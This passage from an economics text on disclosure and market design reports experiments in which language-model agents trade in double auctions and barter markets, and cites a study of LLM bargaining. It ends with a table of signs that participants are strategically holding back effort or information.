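With exact figures, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models that Erdogan and colleagues tested, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. The prices still ranked buyers and sellers in almost the right order. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs that the auction formed could have produced more than 99 percent of the possible gains if they had all traded. The losses came from well-matched pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked. All six combinations of agents from different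 models did worse with exact figures, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points.

Exact figures were more useful when the agents had to find out what to trade. In a second experiment, two agents exchanged several kinds of goods. With two kinds, exact figures helped some models and hurt others. With ten kinds, they helped nine of the ten models, because good exchanges were harder to find. When the researchers gave the exact figures to a mediator that proposed exchanges to maximise total gains, the results were close to the best possible. In the same markets, agents who negotiated directly did better when they knew only rankings. This supports having participants report to a designer rather than to each other, although the mediator was given the true values and did not have to persuade anyone to reveal them.

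Unlike Jana and Karl, the agents in the double auction had no next day, so their behaviour shows a different way disclosure does harm. It does not show whether language models would hide their values over repeated rounds. The confidence intervals reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again. The researchers also chose markets with particular features, so losses in real markets may differ in size.

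Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, study language models that bargain over several rounds with private information, as a supplier and its customer might. The level of patience specified in the agents' prompts accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how they divided the gains. This matters for the pricing algorithms in the previous section, which rely on buyers being impatient. An impatient advertiser can use a patient agent, and the seller's estimate of her discount factor would then be wrong.

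### Signs that participants are holding back

Each of the signs below can also appear when nobody is hiding anything, so a designer should rule out the other explanations before changing the rules.

| Sign | How to check | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Results bunch just below the level that brings worse terms | Compare with people who face no such level | People treat the level as a goal |
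| Bids or output rise when little of the relationship is left | Compare people whose relationships end at different dates | They have improved with practice |
| Experienced participants hold back more than newcomers | Follow the same people over time | Those who held back least have left |
| Better terms have no effect on average | Separate people by how often the other side has tightened terms before | The change was too small to notice |
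| The same bid earns less after high past bids | Vary past bids at random across separate accounts | High bids drew in stronger rivals |
| Targets become harder to meet after good results, not just higher | Ask people how hard each target is | The good results were partly luck |
| Effort falls once this period's target is safe | Track effort within the period | The bonus is capped |
| Output falls when participants can talk to each other | Compare with groups that cannot talk | They spend working time talking |
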